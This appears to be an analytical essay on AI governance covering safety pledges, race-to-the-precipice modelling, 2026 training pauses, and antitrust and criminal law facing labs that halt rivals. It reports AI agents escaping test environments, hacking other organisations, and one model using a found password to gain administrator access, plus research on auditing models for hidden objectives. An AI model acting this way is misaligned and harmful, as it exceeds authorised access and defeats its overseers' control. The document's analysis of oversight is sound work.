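Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that companies train their AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately and publish the rules it follows. They also say companies should let auditors check the AI for hidden loyalties, monitor how their own staff use internal models, and share the most powerful abilities with several independent parties. They say governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and require it to obey the law.

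The refusal rule conflicts with corrigibility, because an AI that blocks a coup has to disobey its own developers. An AI could combine the two by refusing to take part in a coup but not resisting shutdown. The executive could then retrain it until it stopped refusing. So the rule protects against a coup only if retraining requires the approval of several people, some of whom the executive can't dismiss.

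Sharing a model's abilities conflicts with security, but less than it seems to, because the company can keep the weights. It could let its board, a government agency and an outside evaluator use the same model as the executives through a monitored interface, so that people who might have to oppose the executives get advice as good as theirs.

Finding a hidden loyalty in an AI model is a technical problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had neither its weights nor its training data, did not. This suggests that auditors need access to a model's weights or training data, although the researchers planted the goal knowing that people would look for it, and a plotter would hide one more carefully.

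### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-like access. This is the best of the current safeguards, because an evaluator who works in the building can notice things that no report mentions. Evaluators also depend on the company less than staff do, particularly if they take no payment from it, as was the case with METR at Anthropic.

But the companies withhold commercial secrets, including the training details that helped the three successful teams. Evaluators also can't stop the company. They can tell the public if their agreement allows it, or the board if it is willing to listen. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support evaluators, but Long Yue reports that the companies disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

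Companies can more easily meet requirements for written reports without changing anything. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and follow another. Anthropic's own policy may well be the stricter one, but an auditor who checks only the legal document would still miss how the company decides. The board committees and outside auditors that companies accepted in the White House accord in September could have the same problem.

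Employees know more than any auditor, and companies have ways to keep them quiet. Until 2024 OpenAI could threaten to cancel the shares of departing staff who wouldn't sign a promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and Altman apologised.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose work concerns serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers who can deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who takes the same evidence to a research group or a newspaper can't count on the law's protection. If OpenAI's three researchers shared evidence of danger with an outside organisation, they may have chosen a recipient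 the law doesn't cover.

Whistleblowing works better against broken rules than against lawful decisions. An employee can report a skipped test or a falsified record, but if a chief executive lawfully shortens a pause from three months to one, there may be nothing to report. And as AI takes over the research, fewer people will be close enough to the work to notice problems.

### How to tell whether a safeguard binds

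Outsiders can't tell whether a safeguard binds a company's executives until the executives want to set it aside. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delayed training run were both choices that management announced, so they are some evidence about the managers but little evidence about whether anyone could have forced them. More useful evidence would be a decision that someone else imposed on management and that held after a month of lost sales, such as OpenAI's committee blocking a release that Altman wanted or Anthropic's trust replacing a director over the founders' objections.

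Outsiders could learn some things sooner if Anthropic published the full trust agreement and any agreements that limit how the trustees vote. Evaluators could publish their contracts, which would show whether the company can delete a finding it dislikes. An employee who reported a danger and still has the same job and the same access a year later would reassure colleagues more than a policy would.

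The companies could also rehearse a dispute between the board and the chief executive. A board could order an unannounced stop to a training run and have an evaluator time how long it took. The evaluator would then watch what happened when the chief executive told the engineers to restart it. As AI takes over the engineers' work, the company would have to repeat the exercise with the AI systems that control the machines, because in a dispute like the one in 2023, the side whose instructions those systems followed would control the company.

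## Whether a company under commercial pressure would slow down

Even if the engineers and the AI systems would obey an order to stop, somebody has to give that order while rivals carry on. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice mathematically. Its teams have no customers, shareholders or bills to pay, so they cut corners on safety only because of the race.

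### How a lead buys safety

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

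A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the other teams. With *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*, which then becomes its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). So it has no reason to overtake as long as

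*s* − *Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, and its expected payoff from staying behind is already 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by hurrying. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is better for it than the 0.4 it would get by staying behind. The leader would lose the race, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 50 per cent.

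If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises from 40 to 80 per cent. If the lead stays at 0.3 but the enmity grows to 1, the risk rises to 70 per cent. With the lower enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 although its lead is only 0.3, because the second team would rather lose to a careful rival than win recklessly. So a company that its rivals trust can take more precautions than its lead alone would allow. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Shared ownership may also help a little. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and would gain something if Anthropic won.

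Adding teams raises the risk because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities run from 0 to 1, the average gap is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With an enmity of 0.5, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
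| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting corners would put it ahead. An outside evaluator who published measurements of every company's unreleased models would move the industry from the middle row to the bottom one, which is safer in this example. But when the teams are completely hostile and skimping on safety gains them little, Armstrong and colleagues find that it is safer for each team to know only its own capability. Publishing the exact gaps between companies could then increase the risk.

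The model also leaves out things that matter to a real leader. Its race ends when somebody wins, but a real company that built a safe AI first would still have less careful companies behind it. Its only accident is the final disaster, while real companies also have smaller accidents before then, which hurt the company that has them.

### A pledge that lasts as long as the lead

Anthropic's safety policy has moved in the direction the model would predict. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop scaling or deploying its AI if the AI approached certain dangerous abilities before adequate safeguards were ready, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic was then worth about $4 billion.

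By February 2025 Anthropic had more to lose from a delay. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, recounts that safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic was about to release the model, competitors were rushing to release theirs, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release for nearly a week of tests, a decision he later called painful. The tests showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared.

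In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says the new policy contains "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Anthropic still promises to delay dangerous work if it has a significant lead. A comment on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong post about an imagined pause, quotes the terms, under which Anthropic would delay development and deployment "as needed" until it had a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or had lost its lead.

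With a two-month lead, the promise requires a delay of at most two months, and a company level with its nearest rival has promised nothing. Keeping the promise would probably use up the whole lead, but Anthropic itself judges how large that lead is and whether the risk is contained. Since it can't see its rivals' unreleased models, it could honestly estimate that its lead is small and carry on. Outsiders would struggle to show that the estimate was wrong, and Anthropic keeps shipping all its products until it decides that the conditions apply.

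The old pledge had a problem too. If Anthropic had kept it while its rivals were level, a less careful company might have taken the lead, like the leader in the example who chose 0.8. Some people who promoted such pledges say they expected them to work mainly by leading to regulation. The new version is probably a better description of what any company would do. But under it, Plan C, in which the leading company slows down alone, works only if that company has a lead and admits it.

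### The halts of 2026

Several halts in 2026 are better evidence than the policies. OpenAI gave the dates of its August pause in a September post, *Path to Astra*. The AI Futures Project made the cost estimates for Anthropic, and its estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that the company keeps to the wait throughout.

| Halt | Trigger | Length | Likely cost | Who could check | What kept going |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
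| OpenAI's August pause in some training | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; until 28 August for its largest planned run | Weeks of work on new models | OpenAI's staff | GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent escaped its training environment | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards | "Real", according to OpenAI | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra by November |
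| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits | The planned October release never happened | Some weeks of sales of a better model | Anyone, for the missing release | Sales of earlier models |
| Anthropic's training delay | A higher standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January | Two or three days of overall progress | Anthropic's staff | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November |
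| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Each new model that advances the frontier | 14 days | About two weeks' delay to fully automated research | Anthropic's staff | Sales, and safety research with the new model |

OpenAI's halts all followed an accident or a bad test result. Of these, the shelved release is the best evidence that the company would slow down under commercial pressure, because it cost sales and outsiders could see that the model hadn't appeared. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. But stopping after an accident can be good business, since customers and regulators are watching.

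A company can also have an accident that outsiders don't hear about for months. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal.

Anthropic's earlier halts also followed accidents. Four of its models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV. One model kept pursuing an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments.

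The November delay is different because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. That makes it the best available evidence that a company will stop before something goes wrong. But it was also one of the least disruptive halts in the table, since the rest of Anthropic's research continued. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong, where a commenter asked whether the pause was real. Anthropic might just have finished *pretraining*, the long first stage of building a model, on its next few systems and be using its chips for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. This is plausible, because in early November it had three finished but unreleased models.

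Another commenter replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would expose it. That may be true, but moving chips from one stage of training to another is legal, so an employee who noticed might not see anything to report. A third commenter said that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic may have lost little of its lead over OpenAI, even if its delay was genuine.

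The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone records which jobs use the new model. An embedded evaluator could classify the work and record the jobs if the company allowed it. The same blog says Anthropic is also holding back some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. This measure is less publicised, but it costs Anthropic sales and customers can see it.

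### Computing bills and shareholders

Anthropic's contracts would make a longer halt difficult. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. About half is due by the end of 2030, which works out to roughly $9 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month.

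Other totals are lower because they count different things. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing alone, and up to $750 billion with leased chips. An earlier, confidential version of the prospectus put the minimum at $518 billion over a decade, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic would owe about 80 per cent of that whether or not it used the computers.

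Anthropic's customers are much freer to leave. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and Kahn reports that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Discussing its commitments in its prospectus, Anthropic says, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

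A short pause in training doesn't threaten a company's finances much, because the company could use its chips to serve customers or do safety research instead. Anthropic will be paying SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity it ordered, according to Hindustan Times, so leaving those chips idle for six weeks would waste about $4.3 billion. Putting them to other uses would avoid that waste, and Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing.

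A company that pauses for longer risks losing customers to a rival with a better model. Anthropic's third quarter provides some evidence of how fast this happens. Its revenue grew 45 per cent, which Mowshowitz calls poor by its standards. He attributes the slowdown largely to a period when its models compared poorly with others, as customers disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

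If a three-month Plan C pause stopped that growth completely, Anthropic would earn $16.8 billion in the next quarter instead of about $24.4 billion, a loss of $7.6 billion. Mowshowitz says it had $131 billion on hand in October, before it sold shares to the public, so it could cover that loss many times over. It could less easily afford to spend a year or two behind its rivals while its computing bills rose and customers left.

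Investors add a different kind of pressure, because they bought shares on the strength of a plan. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus makes recursive self-improvement the core of the business and says the company will lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks it plays down how much the company would give up for safety and treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together. But the prospectus did warn investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind. A month after it was filed, Amodei asked Congress to put a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

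David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while conceding that capability might outpace safety. OpenAI will face the same pressure if it goes public. When Anthropic filed confidentially for an IPO in June, Fortune (2026) interpreted this as a sign that it wanted to go public before OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's lead in the AI race could be fleeting, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion.

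Going public also helps outsiders, because a company has to tell investors about risks it might otherwise keep quiet. Outsiders learned about the training delay from the prospectus a month before Amodei presented it in his essay.

The market's reaction to the essay is hard to read. The shares closed up 15.9 per cent that day, at $106.45, according to WPXI, but the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it. Tech Trenches concludes that investors didn't see six weeks as a cost. That seems right, but they might react differently to six months, or to a pause while a competitor was releasing something better.

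### Structures meant to reduce the pressure

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors a reason to accept lower profits but doesn't determine how much lower. OpenAI has the same legal form, so the form alone doesn't make either company more likely than the other to keep its promises.

The founders' control of Anthropic may protect it more from shareholder pressure. According to Mint, each founder can sell or give away 98 per cent of the stock they held at the listing and still keep a vote in the special share that gives the founders their majority, so shareholders angry about a pause couldn't easily vote them out. A founder who had given away most of their stock would also lose little personally if the share price fell.

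Another feature could instead discourage a pause. Anthropic has a wholly owned public benefit subsidiary that will hold a little under 5 per cent of its shares. Each time the share price rises by half, the board may add up to another 2 per cent to the subsidiary's holdings. The arrangement is generous, but it ties the company's charitable work to its share price. A director who opposed a pause could sincerely argue that it would take money away from good causes.

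Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. They said a safe superintelligence would be the company's only goal and product, which would protect its work from short-term commercial pressures. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and investors valued it at $32 billion, though it had nothing to sell. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever became chief executive. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company still planned to go straight to superintelligence, but that this might change because the work could take a long time and because there was value in the world seeing powerful AI in use.

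A company that sells nothing can pause without losing customers, but it has trouble reaching a position where its pause would matter. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, about three times what Safe Superintelligence had raised by April 2025. Investors who fund research also expect a return eventually. The teams in the 2013 model sell nothing either, yet they still skimp on safety because another team might win.

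### What would tell the two readings apart

Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings are partly marketing. Each one in 2026 came around the time of a product launch or a financing event, and the November delay lasts until Anthropic decides it has met a standard that only Anthropic sets. The writer admits to having no proof that anyone timed the warnings. Anthropic releases a model every few weeks and spent half the year preparing to go public, so almost any statement it made would have come near a launch or a financing event.

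*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejects the charge of hypocrisy and says Anthropic suffered real harm in the spring because of one of its safety positions, and that the harm continues. Amodei likewise points to the company's sacrifices, such as holding back Mythos.

Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post about the delay, explained why a sincere company might still refuse to stop for good. Suppose it thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if it gets there first and 60 per cent if somebody else does. Leaving the race would then make everyone less safe, but the same figures can justify long delays. If a delay raised the 80 per cent to 82, it would be worth taking as long as the risk of losing first place was below about 9 per cent. If it raised the 80 per cent to 90, a risk of up to one in three would be acceptable. Anthropic could publish its estimates of these probabilities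 so that outsiders could see whether its delays were as long as its reasoning implied.

Another commenter didn't expect Amodei to fake a pause now, because he would lose trust for very little gain. The commenter thought the temptation would come when superintelligence was only a few months off. A company benefits from a reputation for keeping promises while it still has deals to make and staff to recruit, but much less if it expects to win everything within months. So even a long series of genuine small sacrifices is weak evidence that a company would make the sacrifice that Plan C needs.

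An embedded evaluator could provide better evidence by publishing the share of Anthropic's computing power that went to making models more capable before, during and after the delay. If that share fell from 60 per cent in October to 40 per cent in December while safety research grew, the delay was real, but if it stayed at 60 per cent, the company had only rearranged its work. The evidence would be stronger still if a company stayed stopped after a rival had released a better model and its own sales had begun to fall.

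The next test is in January, when Amodei has to decide whether to extend the delay. Anthropic could state its conditions for ending the delay beforehand, and let METR or another evaluator judge, before training starts, whether it has met them.

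## The law facing a company that halts its rivals

Anthropic needs nobody's permission to extend its own training delay in January, but the law limits how a company can stop a rival's training. The possible methods range from selling a better product, which is lawful, to destroying a data centre, which is a serious crime nearly everywhere. Most of the relevant law is American because the leading companies are, but a company that sells worldwide must also obey EU competition law, and its rivals' home countries have their own criminal codes.

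### Competing and refusing to supply

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, makes it an offence to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize" any part of the country's trade. In United States v. Grinnell (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished deliberately seizing a monopoly from growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Article 102 of the EU's main economic treaty similarly prohibits abusing a dominant position but not holding one. A company that took every customer from its rivals by having better AI would break neither rule.

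The company's plans could still hurt it in court. Under Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan (1993), a plaintiff claiming attempted monopolisation must show anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. Strategy papers that described ending every other advanced AI project would be strong evidence of intent. The two sides would then argue about what the company had done to its rivals.

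American companies can usually refuse to deal with a rival. In 1985 the Supreme Court made an exception for a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen and ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the Court said the Aspen case was at or near the outer limit of liability. An AI lab that has never sold its best model has no such arrangement to end, but one that cut off a rival after years of selling to it would be closer to the Aspen case.

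EU judges are stricter, and ruled in 2025 that it could be illegal for Google to shut an outside developer out of its Android Auto platform, even if the developer could manage without it, unless Google had a good reason such as security. So a dominant laboratory that sold access to its model to everyone except its rivals would have to explain why selling to rivals in particular was too dangerous.

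Sharing a model with a chosen group raises a different problem, because the group might be an illegal combination. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, relays this argument about Project Glasswing, whose members got exclusive access to Mythos Preview. The argument looks weak if the members spend a few months repairing software, but it would get stronger if they kept an advantage over their competitors for years. Refusing access also doesn't halt a rival that can train its own model.

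### Buying the chips or the rival

A company with half of the chips used for advanced AI could match everyone else's combined work without better software. Buying that many chips isn't automatically illegal. In Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons (2007), a sawmill accused a larger competitor of ruining it by bidding up the price of logs. The Supreme Court required proof that the bidding had made the larger company sell its products at a loss, and that the company would probably recover the loss later. A company that buys chips and makes money with them is therefore fairly safe from such a claim.

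Buying chips to keep them idle is much riskier. When the Supreme Court broke up American Tobacco in 1911, the evidence it cited against the company included spending millions of dollars on factories in order to close them.

If a rival has already ordered the chips, persuading the supplier to break the contract is a tort, a civil wrong for which the rival can sue. In 1985 a Texas jury ordered Texaco to pay $10.5 billion for interfering with Pennzoil's agreement to buy part of Getty Oil. Texaco filed for bankruptcy protection and settled with Pennzoil for $3 billion. Offering a higher price before anyone has signed a contract is normally lawful.

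The company could also buy the rival. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". In the Philadelphia National Bank case (1963), the Supreme Court presumed that a merger giving one firm 30 per cent of a concentrated market was illegal. The parties to a large deal must notify the government and wait 30 days. An in-depth review can take most of a year, so a company with a three-month lead could lose all of it waiting. The merged laboratory in Hassabis's plan would face the same rule unless Congress passed a law exempting it.

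### Agreeing to slow down together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts can fine a company up to $100 million and imprison executives for up to ten years, and injured customers can claim three times their losses.

The outcome depends largely on which of two tests a judge applies. If competitors simply agree to produce less, the agreement is illegal *per se*, and no justification can make it legal. Otherwise the judge applies the *rule of reason* and weighs the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, lawyers at Holland & Knight argue that a court would view a promise to slow capability development together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

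Past rulings are discouraging for a company that wants to use safety as a legal defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had stopped taking poor defendants' cases until the city raised their fees. Many people thought the fees were too low, but the boycott was still illegal *per se*. Companies that jointly stopped training AI models until Congress passed an AI law would risk the same ruling.

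Some antitrust specialists are more optimistic. In *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and so helps competition. This is a clever answer to the engineers' case because it claims a benefit to competition rather than a benefit that outweighs competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made their position harder by talking about slowing down, when they could have written common safety procedures and let the delays follow from those.

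Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a pause almost exactly. An agreement is exempt if it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required. AI companies that shared a safety standard would face less legal risk if each were free to exceed it.

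The first lawsuit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), four subscribers sued on behalf of all paying customers, mainly because the heads of the other three companies had publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, so they have to prove that an agreement exists, which is difficult. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour isn't enough to start such a case, and praising an essay doesn't commit a company to a schedule. Four chief executives who each promised to pause for three months if the others did would face much greater legal risk.

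By early October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption covering a joint slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging." According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised a meeting to any laboratory with a concrete concern. The same article reports that Jonathan Kanter, one of his predecessors, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because it's already legal. Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption, Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

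This may all apply to sharing test results, but nobody in government has said it applies to an agreed pause. The Justice Department can tell companies by letter, in advance, whether it would challenge a plan, but the letter wouldn't stop a state or a customer from suing. A 2014 federal statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but doesn't settle whether they can agree on the pace of development. A law on joint research ventures limits the damages they can face, but generally doesn't protect a promise to stop other research.

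The law already allows two better routes. Companies can lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act doesn't cover joint lobbying. The government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The president would have to find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general would have to find that no less restrictive agreement would work. The agreement still wouldn't bind a company that refused to join.

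### Breaking into systems and destroying equipment

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US hacking law. One part covers anyone who knowingly sends a program or command and "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. Nearly any machine connected to the internet counts as a protected computer. Offenders can face up to ten years in prison, or life if they knowingly or recklessly cause death. Victims who suffer enough loss can also sue.

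In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that was meant to spread quietly across the early internet. It multiplied much faster than he expected and crashed computers around the country. He argued that he hadn't intended any damage, but in 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction because the version of the Act then in force required only that he intend the unauthorised access. A company that released software to disable one rival's chips couldn't count on lack of intent as a defence if the software spread to a hospital.

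Physically destroying a data centre would break more laws. A person who uses fire or explosives against property used in interstate commerce faces five to 20 years in a US federal prison, so carrying out "burn all GPUs" literally would be a federal crime. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, where the Criminal Damage Act 1971 covers anyone who "without lawful excuse destroys or damages any property belonging to another". American states have similar laws, and the owner could sue for the value of the machines.

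These penalties would do little to deter a company that already had a decisive strategic advantage. They matter earlier because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also covers conspiracy, so executives who agreed on a specific plan to disable a rival could face charges years before they had an AI able to do it. Discussing pivotal acts in public, as Bensinger recommended, is not a crime.

### What followed the 2026 break-ins

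The closest real test of these laws came in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' systems. Nobody ordered the agents to do it, and none of the companies was trying to halt a rival, so the cases show how officials respond when a company's AI does something that would be a crime if an employee did it.

Federal prosecutors have done little in public. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that it would go after people who built models to commit crimes. No prosecutor had brought charges by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

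The obstacle to prosecution is intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July attack would produce an indictment with a confession in it. Since 1909 American courts have held companies responsible for crimes that employees commit on the job for the company's benefit. An AI agent isn't an employee, so prosecutors would have to persuade a court to extend the rule. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said he wouldn't consider a charge under the present Act.

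Other lawyers think a charge is possible. Elimu Kajunju, also quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company to have such an accident could claim it didn't know its AI might do this. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points to a part of the Act that punishes reckless damage, which might cover a company that removed safeguards while leaving a model connected to the internet. However, that provision still requires the access to be intentional, even if the damage was only reckless, so the problem of intent remains.

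Congress and the Justice Department are both working on the gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Act to people who operate AI agents, Mills reports. In November the department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which will write guidance on prosecuting AI cases, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force can also ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation, which Bracewell expects to slow prosecutors down.

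State officials moved faster because they could use laws that don't require a guilty mind. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under state consumer protection law. Fifteen states led by Iowa demanded information in August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

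Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards and letting its agents enter other people's systems. He also claims that its testing is a *public nuisance*, an activity that harms a whole community. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his lawyers call the attack entirely foreseeable and say OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

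No court has ruled on the claims. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them if a judge counted each of the 80 incidents once, a trivial sum for a company that size, but $5 billion if the judge counted a million misled users instead. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either penalty, because it could slow the company down.

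A company that deliberately used its AI against a rival would get none of the benefit of the doubt that OpenAI has had. Its instructions to the AI would be the evidence of intent. A harder case would be an executive who told an AI system to protect the company's lead and didn't ask how. If people strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid learning it, American courts treat them as if they knew it. After 2026, an AI executive would struggle to claim ignorance.

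### Could a company plead necessity or self-defence?

A company that disabled its rivals might plead necessity, arguing that it had to act because one of them was about to kill everyone. In a US federal court, it would generally have to show that it chose the lesser evil, that the harm was imminent, that its act would directly prevent that harm, and that it had no legal alternative. The Supreme Court has questioned whether federal judges can accept the defence for a crime when Congress hasn't provided for it.

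Protesters have tried a version of this argument over nuclear weapons. In 1984 Carl Kabat and three others took a jackhammer to a missile silo in Missouri, believing they were helping to prevent a nuclear war. A court sentenced two of them to 18 years. In 1986 an appeals court upheld the convictions and rejected their necessity defense, because they had legal ways to oppose the missiles and damaging one silo wouldn't have prevented a war.

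A company able to stop every dangerous project could answer the second point better than Kabat. It would still have to explain why it hadn't taken its evidence to the government, particularly after Washington had restricted Anthropic's Fable model in June. Imminence would be harder to show, because under Yudkowsky's argument the company has to act before a rival's AI is dangerous, while a judge would want proof that the danger had nearly arrived.

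Self-defence requires an imminent unlawful attack, and training an AI model isn't one. If a rival's agents were breaking into the company's computers, the company could block them and repair its own systems, but it couldn't break into the rival's machines to stop them. IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) confirms that Congress has never created a general exception to the hacking law for private companies that strike back. When OpenAI computers were attacking Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face would have had no right to shut them down.

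### Targets abroad and government licences

Attacking a Chinese laboratory would probably be a crime in both the United States and China. The US hacking law covers foreign computers that affect American commerce, and another federal law punishes people who conspire in the United States to destroy property belonging to a foreign government with which the United States is at peace.

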